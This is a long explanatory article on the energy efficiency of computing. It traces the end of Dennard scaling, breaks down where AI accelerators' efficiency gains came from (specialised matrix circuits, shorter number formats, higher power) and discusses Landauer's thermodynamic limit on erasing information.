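*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* traces the fall in supply voltage from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Voltage has hardly changed since. Twenty years later, Intel quoted the power savings of its newest process at supply voltages of 0.75 and 1.1 volts, according to *Intel details 18A process technology* in Tom's Hardware.

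Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling range from 2000 to 2007, partly because they refer to different events. Voltage began to fall more slowly around 2000, leakage reached its limit within the power budget a few years later, and clock speeds levelled off between about 2004 and 2007.

### The slowdown in the measurements

Koomey's original study did not examine the years after 2000 separately. When he went back to the same data, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since then, and he attributed the change to the end of Dennard scaling. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he adds that data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the new line. AMD supplied those data, and its engineer Sam Naffziger was Koomey's co-author, but other measurements give similar results:

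| Hardware | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Koomey's computers | After 2000 | 2.6 |
| Servers, on an industry power benchmark | 2009–2016 | 2.9 |
| GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | About 15 years to 2023 | 2.7 |
| Most efficient supercomputer | 2013–2023 | 2.6 |

The server figure comes from Koomey and Naffziger's article in Electronic Design, and Ho and colleagues cite the GPU figure. The last row follows from *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), in which the best supercomputer's efficiency rose from 4.5 to 65.4 billion operations per second per watt.

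A doubling time of 2.6 years means a 14-fold gain per decade. Five generations of full Dennard scaling would have given a gain of 1.4¹⁵, or about 156-fold, while five generations at constant voltage would have given only 1.4⁵, or 5.4-fold. On these assumptions, other improvements contributed a factor of nearly three per decade, which offset only a small part of the gain lost when voltage stopped falling.

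Koomey and Naffziger found faster progress in typical use, where efficiency doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. Most computers work at full load only 1–2% of the time, so engineers could save a lot of energy by cutting idle power. Lower idle power helps a laptop far more than an AI accelerator that spends months training a model. The faster progress is also temporary, because once idle power is close to zero, the energy used at full load dominates again.

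The efficiency trend continued without a visible gap when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. It later slowed even though computers still used transistors and transistor counts kept rising. A forecaster who watched only for the end of silicon, or only for the end of Moore's law, would have missed the slowdown. The historical data also gave little warning. Koomey's original study still described a steady trend from 1946 to 2009, although efficiency had been growing more slowly since about 2000. The useful warning came from physics. In 1974, Dennard and his colleagues had identified the quantity that would not scale, although they did not say when it would matter.

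### What replaced lower voltages

Manufacturers first responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. A circuit that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation. Two cores at half speed can therefore do the same work as one at full speed using less energy. In measurements by Dennard, Cai and Kumar, energy per operation varied with voltage to the power 2.5, so lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.8 saves about 43%.

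They projected that two generations of shrinking, with slightly lower voltages, would allow four times as many cores at the same total power, each 32% faster. That would be a 5.3-fold gain in about four years. At Koomey's measured pace, efficiency rose about 2.9-fold in that time. The projection assumed that engineers could eliminate random differences between transistors. Because of these differences, engineers have to set the voltage high enough for the slowest transistors.

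Designers also reduced the energy wasted in idle parts of the chip. Clock gating stops the timing signal to an idle block so that its transistors don't switch, and power gating disconnects the block from the supply so that it doesn't leak. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of a machine that works 1% of the time. Without power gating, it leaks all the time, so its designers have to choose a higher threshold voltage to limit the leakage, and then a supply voltage about 40% higher to keep the machine fast enough. Each operation then uses about twice as much energy.

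New transistor shapes reduce leakage more directly. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel from above, and current can leak along paths further down. In a FinFET, which Intel introduced in 2011, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin ribbons or sheets that the gate surrounds. This better control reduces leakage at a given threshold, so designers can lower the threshold and supply voltages a little. Intel (2026) reports that processor cores with its gate-all-around transistors and a new power supply layout run about 30% faster at 0.5 volts than cores with FinFETs. No shape can restore Dennard scaling at room temperature, because even a perfect gate doesn't change the thermal spread of the electrons.

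The new layout in Intel's comparison is backside power delivery. Chips have traditionally carried both power and signals in the layers of wiring above the transistors. Power has to pass through many thin wires to reach the transistors, and the voltage sags whenever part of the chip suddenly draws more current. Designers set the supply voltage higher than most transistors need so that the worst-placed ones still work. Moving the power wires to the back of the chip shortens the path and leaves more room for signals on the front. Intel reports that the worst sags shrank about tenfold, which allowed 5–6% higher clock speeds.

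All of these are design changes in the sense used here, since the device is still a silicon transistor in a CMOS circuit.

### Wires and memory

A smaller transistor has a smaller capacitance, but a wire's capacitance per unit of length barely depends on its size. Ho and colleagues put it at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and report little improvement over the past one or two decades. Charging and discharging one millimetre of wire at 0.75 volts therefore takes about 0.11 picojoules in any generation. Shrinking saves energy in a wire only if it shortens the wire, and designers have generally used the space they gained to add circuits. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that wires already accounted for about half of switching power in 2004.

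Their rough figures for modern chips show how much more energy it takes to move data farther. A 16-bit floating-point operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, and sending one bit across the chip uses about 0.6. Reading one bit from DRAM, which is on separate chips, uses about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes around 500 times as much energy as multiplying it.

Another problem is that thinner wires slow signals down. When a copper wire is nearly as narrow as the distance an electron travels between collisions, electrons scatter off its surfaces and its resistance rises faster than its width shrinks. To compensate, designers have to add amplifiers along the wire, which use some of the energy that shorter wires had saved.

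Chips can access DRAM less often by keeping data in SRAM, fast memory on the processor chip, but SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, the cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in both the N5 and N3E generations, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). Lapedus gives the same size for N2, the next generation, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. TSMC still increased SRAM density by 19%, from 32 million bits per square millimetre at N5 to 38.1 million at N2, by using less space for the circuits around the cells. The density of its logic circuits nearly doubled between the same two generations.

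An SRAM cell is hard to shrink because reading and writing have conflicting requirements. A transistor strong enough to overwrite the stored bit easily may also disturb it during a read. In very small transistors, random differences in the number and position of doping atoms can upset this balance, and a chip has hundreds of millions of cells that must all work. These differences also make SRAM unreliable at low voltage, which limits how far designers can lower the supply voltage.

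### Savings per generation in 2025 and 2026

For each new process, manufacturers state how much less power a circuit uses at the same speed. Process names such as N2 or 18A no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. The last column converts each saving into operations per joule.

| New process | Compared with | Power saved | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 (2025) | N3E | 30% | 1.4-fold |
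| TSMC N2P | N3E | 36% | 1.6-fold |
| TSMC A16 (2027) | N2P | 15–20% | 1.2-fold |
| TSMC A14 (2028) | N2 | 25–30% | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Intel 18A (2025) | Intel 3 | 38% | 1.6-fold |
| Intel 18A-P | 18A | 18% | 1.2-fold |
| Samsung 2 nm (2025) | Second 3 nm process | 7% | 1.08-fold |

Intel's gain was large because it introduced gate-all-around transistors and backside power in one step. TSMC split them between two processes, putting the new transistors in N2 and backside power in A16. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that volume production of A16 has moved from 2026 to 2027.

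Buyers can't have all of the advertised gains at once. TSMC offers N2P as either 36% less power at the same speed or 18% more speed at the same power. Chipmakers also choose the test circuits, and early targets can be far off. *Samsung Updates Foundry Roadmap* (Shilov, 2023) gave Samsung's target for its 2-nanometre process as a 25% gain in power efficiency. By late 2025 the company put the gain at 8%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025).

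TSMC claims a 4.2-fold gain in efficiency from N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*. This is a doubling every 4.8 years. The gain comes in four major steps of about 1.43-fold each, almost exactly what shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 at constant voltage would give.

The match is a coincidence, because transistors no longer shrink that much. TSMC expects A14 to hold about 1.2 times as many transistors per unit of area as N2, which is equivalent to a *k* of only 1.1. That shrinkage alone would save about 9% of the energy per switch. The rest of the expected 27% has to come from better transistors, wiring and circuit layout. Each generation also now takes two and a half years on average instead of two.

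### Cost per transistor

Shrinking transistors used to make them cheaper as well as more efficient, because each new generation of finished wafer (the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips) held twice as many transistors and cost only a little more. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, the cost per transistor fell 20–30% a year in that period, halving every two to three years.

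Cost per transistor appears to have stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which reached mass production around 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued this in 2014. Or-Bach had a commercial interest in the claim, but Semiconductor Digest reports that Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion at an industry conference in 2023. Shah found that the cost had fallen by 30% per generation until 28 nanometres and had stayed flat since.

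More recently, *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the cost of manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip will rise from about $5.4 at N5 to about $11 at A16. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin considers anything from the high single digits to the low teens plausible for A16, but he is more confident that the cost is rising. Equipping a factory to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16, partly because manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. Large chips are also more likely to contain a defect.

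Wafer prices give a rough estimate of the cost per transistor. TrendForce cites a report that TSMC charges about 50% more for 2-nanometre wafers than for the previous generation. TSMC says its 2-nanometre N2P process has 1.15 times the chip density of its 3-nanometre N3E process, so each transistor would cost about 30% more (1.5/1.15 ≈ 1.3). The wafer prices include TSMC's profit, which strong demand from AI companies may have raised.

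Farmer and Lafond's method gave an interval of 16 to 1,400 times cheaper for transistors after ten years, so a decade of flat costs is far outside that range.

Computation can still get cheaper if each transistor does more useful work or manufacturers accept lower profits. But if these cost estimates are even roughly right, cheaper transistors can't explain the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for AI chips.

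## Where the efficiency gains of AI chips have come from

Better transistors explain only part of the gains in AI chips' energy efficiency, and much of the rest came from design changes. Engineers devoted more of each chip to matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, and used numbers with fewer bits. They also built larger chips that draw more power, which adds speed but little efficiency.

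### How fast accelerators improve

Epoch AI's 2026 overview reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips has grown 40% a year, the same rate it found in 2024 for 16-bit arithmetic on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015.

The 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) repeats, was uneven. Growth was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but does about 37 times as much work per dollar, which also averages 49% a year over nine years. Across all chip generations since the early 2010s, however, Epoch AI's overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year.

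Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found faster growth in energy efficiency. They collected the specifications of 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted exponential trends to the whole set and to the fastest chip of each year. For power, they used thermal design power, the heat a chip's cooling system must be able to remove.

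Two other studies help compare the estimates. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, used Epoch AI's hardware data to work out when regenerating an image becomes cheaper than storing it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures whole systems and attributes almost all of their efficiency gains to better chips.

| Measure | Source and sample | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
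|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | Epoch AI, leading chips | 40% | 2.1 |
| Energy efficiency | Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest Nvidia chip each year, 16-bit | 55% | 1.57 |
| Energy efficiency | Zheng and colleagues, data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 45% | 1.9 |
| Energy efficiency | Zheng and colleagues, shortest format on each chip | 72% | 1.3 |
| Energy efficiency | *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whole systems | 34% | 2.4 |
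| Speed | Del Sozzo and colleagues, all 102 chips, 16-bit | 62% | 1.4 |
| Performance per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues, chips with known prices, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |

The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different chips and circuits. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre chips have contained Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add matrices, alongside ordinary arithmetic circuits. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with Tensor Cores and shorter number formats providing additional gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both kinds of circuit in one series because the circuits compete for the same space on the chip. Their method shows how fast a buyer's best option improved, while Rahman's comes closer to showing the rate of improvement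 without Tensor Cores.

The longer Nvidia series also includes a change of number format. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series uses their 32-bit speeds. Part of the measured growth therefore comes from halving the length of the numbers.

### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the GPU industry's counterpart to Moore's law. In the version Nvidia presented in 2024, the speed of its AI chips rose about 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. The highest rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found under any definition was 73% a year.

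The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of about four. The B200 figure also assumes structured sparsity, in which the chip skips half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This doubles the advertised speed, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that programmers mostly ignored the feature because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. Nvidia no longer advertises sparse speeds for Rubin, its new chip for 2026.

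Without these two factors, the gain is 132-fold, or 84% a year. The average across all 102 chips is 62% a year, which would have raised speed 48-fold over the same eight years. The rate since the P100 is higher partly because Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores the year after that chip, so the comparison includes that jump and averages it over only eight years.

In a headline, Wccftech credits Nvidia's Rubin platform with 40 million times more compute in ten years. A single Rubin chip does 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 1,800 times the P100's 16-bit speed, so most of the claimed increase must come from using more chips.

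### From the P100 to the B200

Energy per operation is a better measure of progress than speed. Zheng and colleagues calculated it by dividing each chip's power by its peak 16-bit speed. The P100 of 2016 used 14.14 joules per trillion operations, the A100 of 2020 used 1.28, and the B200 of 2024 used 0.44. Efficiency rose 32-fold in eight years, doubling every 1.6 years on average.

Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years and 2.9-fold in the next four. The doubling time lengthened from 1.2 years to 2.6 years, the pace Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000.

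TSMC's figures allow an estimate of how much of this came from better transistors. Each major step in its recent processes improves efficiency about 1.43-fold. The A100's 7-nanometre process came two steps after the P100's 16-nanometre process, and the B200 uses a refined version of the 5-nanometre process that came next. If the earlier steps saved as much as the recent ones, transistors contributed about a factor of 2 to the gain from the P100 to the A100 and about 1.4 to the gain from the A100 to the B200.

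| Source of gain | P100 to A100 | A100 to B200 | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better transistors | about 2 | about 1.4 | Yes, but in small steps |
| Specialised circuits and other design | about 5.4 | about 2 | Partly, with diminishing returns |
| **Efficiency at 16 bits** | **11** | **2.9** | |
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | – | 4 | No |
| **Efficiency, including shorter numbers** | **11** | **about 12** | |
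| Higher power per chip | 1.3 | 2.5 | Adds speed, not efficiency |

The estimate for specialised circuits includes any gain that the process steps don't explain, so it depends on the savings assumed for each step. A comparison between manufacturers supports the estimate. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's V100 reached 5.1 times the 16-bit speed of AMD's best data-centre GPU in 2017. Only the V100 had matrix circuits, called Tensor Cores. Both chips came out that year and had similar power limits, so most of the difference probably came from these circuits.

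After 2020, shorter number formats became the largest source of gains. A developer who moved from 16-bit arithmetic on the A100 to 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 gained about as much efficiency as in the previous four years. The overall trend looks smooth because one large design change followed another.

### How matrix circuits save energy

Before an ordinary processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the numbers from local storage and send them to the arithmetic circuit. These steps can use more energy than the multiplication. A first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices with one instruction and added a third matrix to the result. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so the energy used to handle the instruction is spread over 128 operations.

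The circuit also reads less data. Sixty-four separate multiplications would need 128 input numbers, but two 4 × 4 matrices contain only 32, each used four times. Later generations of Tensor Cores handle larger matrices and reuse each number more often.

The savings shrink as the overhead disappears. Suppose an ordinary circuit spends nine units of energy on overhead for each unit it spends on arithmetic. Cutting the overhead tenfold lowers the total from 10 units to 1.9, a 5.3-fold gain. A second tenfold cut lowers it to 1.09, a further 1.7-fold gain, and a third adds only 8%.

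Real chips have already used up much of this potential. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the arithmetic for a 16-bit operation takes 0.15 trillionths of a joule. The B200 uses 0.44 trillionths of a joule per operation in total, so removing all the overhead would improve efficiency less than threefold unless the arithmetic also used less energy.

Designers can still specialise chips for AI by removing functions it doesn't need. Nvidia's chips reached their highest 64-bit speed with the H100 in 2022. Later chips have less 64-bit circuitry, which left more room for Tensor Cores. AMD kept its 64-bit circuits, and its best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. This method is also limited, because a chip has only so many circuits that AI doesn't need.

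### Why shorter numbers are a one-time gain

Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the length of the numbers twice, which gives a fourfold gain in speed at the same power. Zheng and colleagues' trends fit this well. Energy per operation fell 31% a year at 16 bits and 42% a year at each chip's shortest number format. Over eight years, the difference compounds to a factor of four.

A 4-bit number format can be halved at most twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, which cuts the number of possible values from 16 to four and then to two. Shorter formats also make models less accurate unless developers compensate. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that methods exist for storing a finished model's parameters in 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss.

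The intermediate values that a model computes are harder to shorten. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these values are often a hundred times larger than the rest. A short format that covers the large values can hardly distinguish the small ones from one another. Developers work around this by giving groups of numbers their own scale or keeping the extreme values in a longer format, which offsets some of the energy savings. Epoch AI concludes that formats can shrink little further, if at all.

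### Larger packages and higher power

The B200 is about 106 times as fast as the P100 at 16-bit arithmetic. A factor of 32 came from higher efficiency and the remaining factor of 3.3 from a higher power limit, which rose from about 300 watts to about 1,000. Among the fastest chips in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, power grew 8.6% a year between 2007 and 2025.

The machines that print chips can only expose a limited area at a time. Nvidia overcame this limit in the Blackwell generation by joining two pieces of silicon, called dies, so that they work as one processor. Two dies do about twice the work of one but use about twice the energy, so joining them makes each chip faster but hardly improves operations per joule.

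Larger packages can save some energy indirectly, since data that stays within a package doesn't have to travel between chips. Higher power has a similar benefit because buyers may need fewer chips for the same job, which reduces network traffic, according to Tom's Hardware. It also reports that Nvidia raised Rubin's power limit by 500 watts to 2,300 watts, partly to compete with AMD. The higher limit makes the chip faster, but it also uses more energy per operation.

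### The chips of 2026

Nvidia concentrated on short number formats in Rubin, which it says is in full production. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia doubled the width of the Tensor Cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left it unchanged for 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit speed therefore rose only 1.6-fold, from additional cores and a higher clock speed.

The table gives joules per trillion operations at peak speed. The Rubin ranges cover the two power settings that Hashrate Index lists, about 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts, on the assumption that the chip reaches full speed at both. The figures for shorter formats on the H100 and B200, and for 16 bits on the B300, are based on the assumption that halving the bits halves the energy.

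| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 0.71 | 0.36 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| B300 | 2025 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.05–0.07 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200, even though its transistors are a generation newer. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site is consistent with this. The site's 40,000 Rubin chips do 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, or 0.63 joules per trillion operations, counting all the power the site uses.

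At 4 bits, efficiency rose between 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold in two years, equivalent to doubling every 1.8 to 2.7 years. This figure is more relevant for developers who have already switched to short formats. Since the number of bits stayed the same, it also gives an early indication of how fast efficiency might improve once formats stop shrinking. But it is based on only two chips, and part of the gain came from favouring short formats over long ones.

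### Why real workloads fall short of the peak

All these figures are for a chip computing at its peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia also bases its published speeds on a boosted clock rate, which the chip can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its power limit, and that thermal design power is typically about two-thirds of the maximum power draw. A larger problem is that many AI workloads spend more time and energy moving data than computing.

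A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, using each parameter for many tokens. Then it generates its answer one token at a time, reading its parameters from memory again for each token. Like the first phase, training processes many tokens together, so it comes closer to the chip's peak performance than generation does.

Patel and Singh's figures for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, allow an estimate of the second phase's energy use. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format. At Ho and colleagues' figure of about 5 trillionths of a joule per bit, reading them once takes 5.6 joules. Generating one token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which take 0.06 joules at the B200's peak efficiency. Reading the parameters therefore uses about 90 times as much energy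 as computing with them.

Operators reduce this energy use by serving many users at once, in a batch, so that the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. With a batch of 64, reading the parameters takes 0.09 joules per token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements on real hardware in which a batch of 64 gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule as serving one user at a time.

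Batching doesn't reduce the energy needed to read the intermediate results that the model stores for all the text so far, because each user's text is different. For Llama 3 70B, these results grow to about 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, and reading them takes another 1.7 joules for every new token.

Memory also limits speed. Patel and Singh use a standard formula, the roofline model:

delivered speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

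Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second, which is 22 trillion bytes for Rubin. To reach its 16-bit peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second, Rubin has to do about 180 operations for every byte it reads. The P100 needed only 26 to reach its peak. Generating text for a single user in 16-bit format takes about one operation per byte, so Rubin runs at about half a percent of its peak.

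The gap has grown because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. Among the fastest Nvidia chips, bandwidth per watt doubled every 3.9 years, while 16-bit operations per watt doubled every 1.57 years. At these rates, a decade brings a 6-fold gain for memory and an 83-fold gain for arithmetic. Shorter number formats help both, since a 4-bit parameter also takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one, but this gain too is available only once.

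### When real workloads improve faster than the peak

Delivered efficiency can also rise faster than peak efficiency if designers remove a bottleneck. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how many AI agents a system can serve and allows the software optimisations that commercial operators use. Forkast reports that a system of 72 linked Blackwell Ultra chips served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Peak efficiency explains at most a factor of about 4.5, even if the newer system used 4-bit numbers and the older one 8-bit numbers. The rest must come from memory, faster links between chips and better software.

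In the same test, the Blackwell Ultra system served 26 times as many agents per megawatt as a system with eight AMD chips, although AMD's chip has a slightly higher 16-bit peak. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system itself, so AMD's engineers might have achieved more. Peak efficiency is a poor guide to how efficiently a system serves agents.

Chipmakers now advertise the efficiency of whole systems. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia claims, based on an internal test, that Rubin produces up to ten times as much agent output per unit of energy as Blackwell. *AMD says AI energy efficiency rises fourfold by 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) reports AMD's estimate that its systems became four times as efficient between 2024 and mid-2026. These figures combine hardware, software and a choice of workload, so they can't be added to a trend in operations per joule. Large gains from removing bottlenecks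 are also hard to repeat, because once memory and communication keep up, arithmetic limits the system again.

Independent measurements over a longer period are rarer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared accelerators for local use, from a workstation card to a recent Apple computer, and found that better hardware raised correct answers per joule 5.9-fold. The workstation card was on sale by 2019 and the Apple chip dates from 2024, so this gain took at least five years, although they present it as progress from 2023 to 2025. Efficiency therefore doubled about every two years at the fastest.

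### Whether accelerators restored the old trend

By one measure, AI chips have continued the historical trend in computing efficiency. The 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's fastest chips doubled every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025, the same rate Koomey found for computers between 1946 and 2009. Efficiency rose 32-fold in the eight years from the P100 to the B200, close to the 34-fold gain expected from Koomey's trend.

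But the match depends on the choice of workload and period. It holds for matrix multiplication, while efficiency improved much more slowly for 64-bit arithmetic and for programs limited by memory. Even for matrix multiplication, most of the 16-bit gain came with the first Tensor Cores, and efficiency then doubled only every 2.6 years. Koomey's older trend had a more repeatable source for much of its duration, because Dennard scaling let engineers save energy each time they shrank the transistor.

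Further design changes may follow, as they have so far. GPUs took over from CPUs, and then came Tensor Cores, shorter number formats and tightly linked systems. Patel and Singh consider computing inside or next to the memory chips the most promising near-term way to reduce data movement. This could bring another large gain for text generation, but it would do less for training, where chips already reuse most of the data they read.

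The move to accelerators is best understood as a series of one-time gains on top of a slower trend. If efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years from 2016, it would have risen about 8-fold by 2024. Instead, it rose 32-fold at 16 bits and almost 130-fold for developers who switched to 4 bits. The 4-bit gain is about 15 times what the slower trend would have produced. Those developers keep that advantage, but it will stop growing unless engineers find new design changes of similar size.

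## The thermodynamic minimum for computation

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which almost all computers do constantly. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this minimum in 1961. Present chips use millions of times more energy per operation, so the minimum is a poor guide to the next few generations of chips, but it matters for forecasts that extend efficiency trends by decades. People often apply it to things it doesn't cover.

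### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The simplest memory is a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right one. If the two states are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin).

Resetting the memory to 0 puts the particle in the left valley wherever it started. Only one state is now possible, so the entropy has fallen to *k* ln 1 = 0. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings can't decrease on average, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain an entropy of *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*. Therefore

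*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The minimum energy for a computation depends on how much information it discards, not on how many operations it performs. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues calculate this minimum for an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With random inputs, the output is 0 three quarters of the time. If the circuit discards the inputs, entropy falls by 0.82*k*, so the gate must release at least 0.82 *kT*. Predictable inputs lower the minimum. The paper also analyses an artificial synapse that seldom receives new data and so seldom overwrites its stored value. Its entropy falls by only 0.0006*k* per operation, over a thousand times less than for erasing a full bit.

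### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the principle for about fifty years because the heat is so small. Researchers now calculate the heat from a particle's path and the known forces on it instead of measuring it directly.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a test with a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in water. A laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created the two valleys. To erase the bit, the team lowered the hill from more than 8 *kT* to about 2.2 *kT*, moved the water so that it pushed the bead towards the chosen valley, and raised the hill again. Slower pushes produced less heat. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 *kT* of heat, compared with a predicted 0.69 *kT*. The team averaged the heat over successful runs only, leaving out those in which the bead ended up in the wrong valley.

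Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a higher hill of 13 *kT*. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a 200-nanometre particle, and electrodes pushed it as if the valleys existed. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, again extrapolated to infinite slowness. They then repeated almost the same steps without favouring either valley, so the particle could end up in either and the number of possible states stayed the same. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT*. The comparison is strong evidence that the energy is needed to reduce the number of states, not to move the particle.

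Magnets are closer to practical storage. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014) reset an array of magnets less than 100 nanometres across and calculated the energy from how their magnetisation lagged behind the applied field. One set of runs gave 1.45 ± 0.35 *kT* per bit and another 1.0 ± 0.22 *kT*. The team attributes the excess mainly to small misalignments between the magnets.

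These experiments measure only the energy that goes into the memory itself, not the far larger amount used by the lasers, cameras and electromagnets. They confirm the principle, but they don't show that a complete device could come close to the limit.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that never discarded information would have no minimum energy per operation. An ordinary AND gate discards information because three pairs of inputs give the same output of 0, so the gate can't run backwards. If the gate keeps both inputs and writes its result on a blank bit, no information is lost.

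The obvious objection is that the computer would soon fill up with old results, and erasing them would cost as much as before. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, answered this in 1973. In his scheme, the computer works in three stages:

1. It runs the program with reversible gates and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which turns all the intermediate results back into blank memory.

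Only the input and the answer remain. The user may eventually want to erase these too, but the minimum energy needed depends on their size, not on the length of the computation. A 70-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit format takes up about 10¹² bits. Erasing them at the Landauer limit would release about three billionths of a joule, however many operations the training took.

The scheme roughly doubles the number of steps and needs memory for all the intermediate results. It also assumes the computer makes no errors, because correcting an error erases information about what went wrong.

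Experiments support the distinction between erasing and computing. In *Logical and thermodynamical reversibility*, Dago and Bellon (2023) flipped a bit stored in the position of a tiny vibrating beam. A flip loses no information, since a second flip restores the original value. They removed the energy barrier between the beam's two positions for half an oscillation, or 0.34 milliseconds, let the beam swing to the other side and restored the barrier. All 2,000 attempts succeeded. On average, a flip dissipated 0.46 ± 0.04 *kT* through friction with the remaining air, less than the minimum for erasing a bit. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites another reversible operation that dissipated only 0.01 *kT*. Engineers have also built reversible chips, though none has displaced conventional ones.

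### The cost of reliability

Heat makes the particle in a memory jitter, and occasionally it gains enough energy to cross the hill by accident. For a hill of height *E*, the chance of this at each opportunity is roughly

error probability ≈ *e*^(−*E*/*kT*)

In the bead experiment, the bead crossed a hill of 2.2 *kT* about once every 10 seconds and a hill of 8 *kT* about once every 3,000 seconds. The ratio of 300 roughly matches the formula's prediction of *e*^5.8, or 330.

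A chip needs a much higher hill because it has so many chances to fail. Suppose the H100's 80 billion transistors each have a billion chances to fail per second. To average one error a year, the chip can fail only once in 2.5 × 10²⁷ chances. The natural logarithm of that number is 63, so *E* must be about 63 *kT*, or 90 times the Landauer limit. Allowing one error per second, over 30 million times as many, lowers the requirement only to 46 *kT*.

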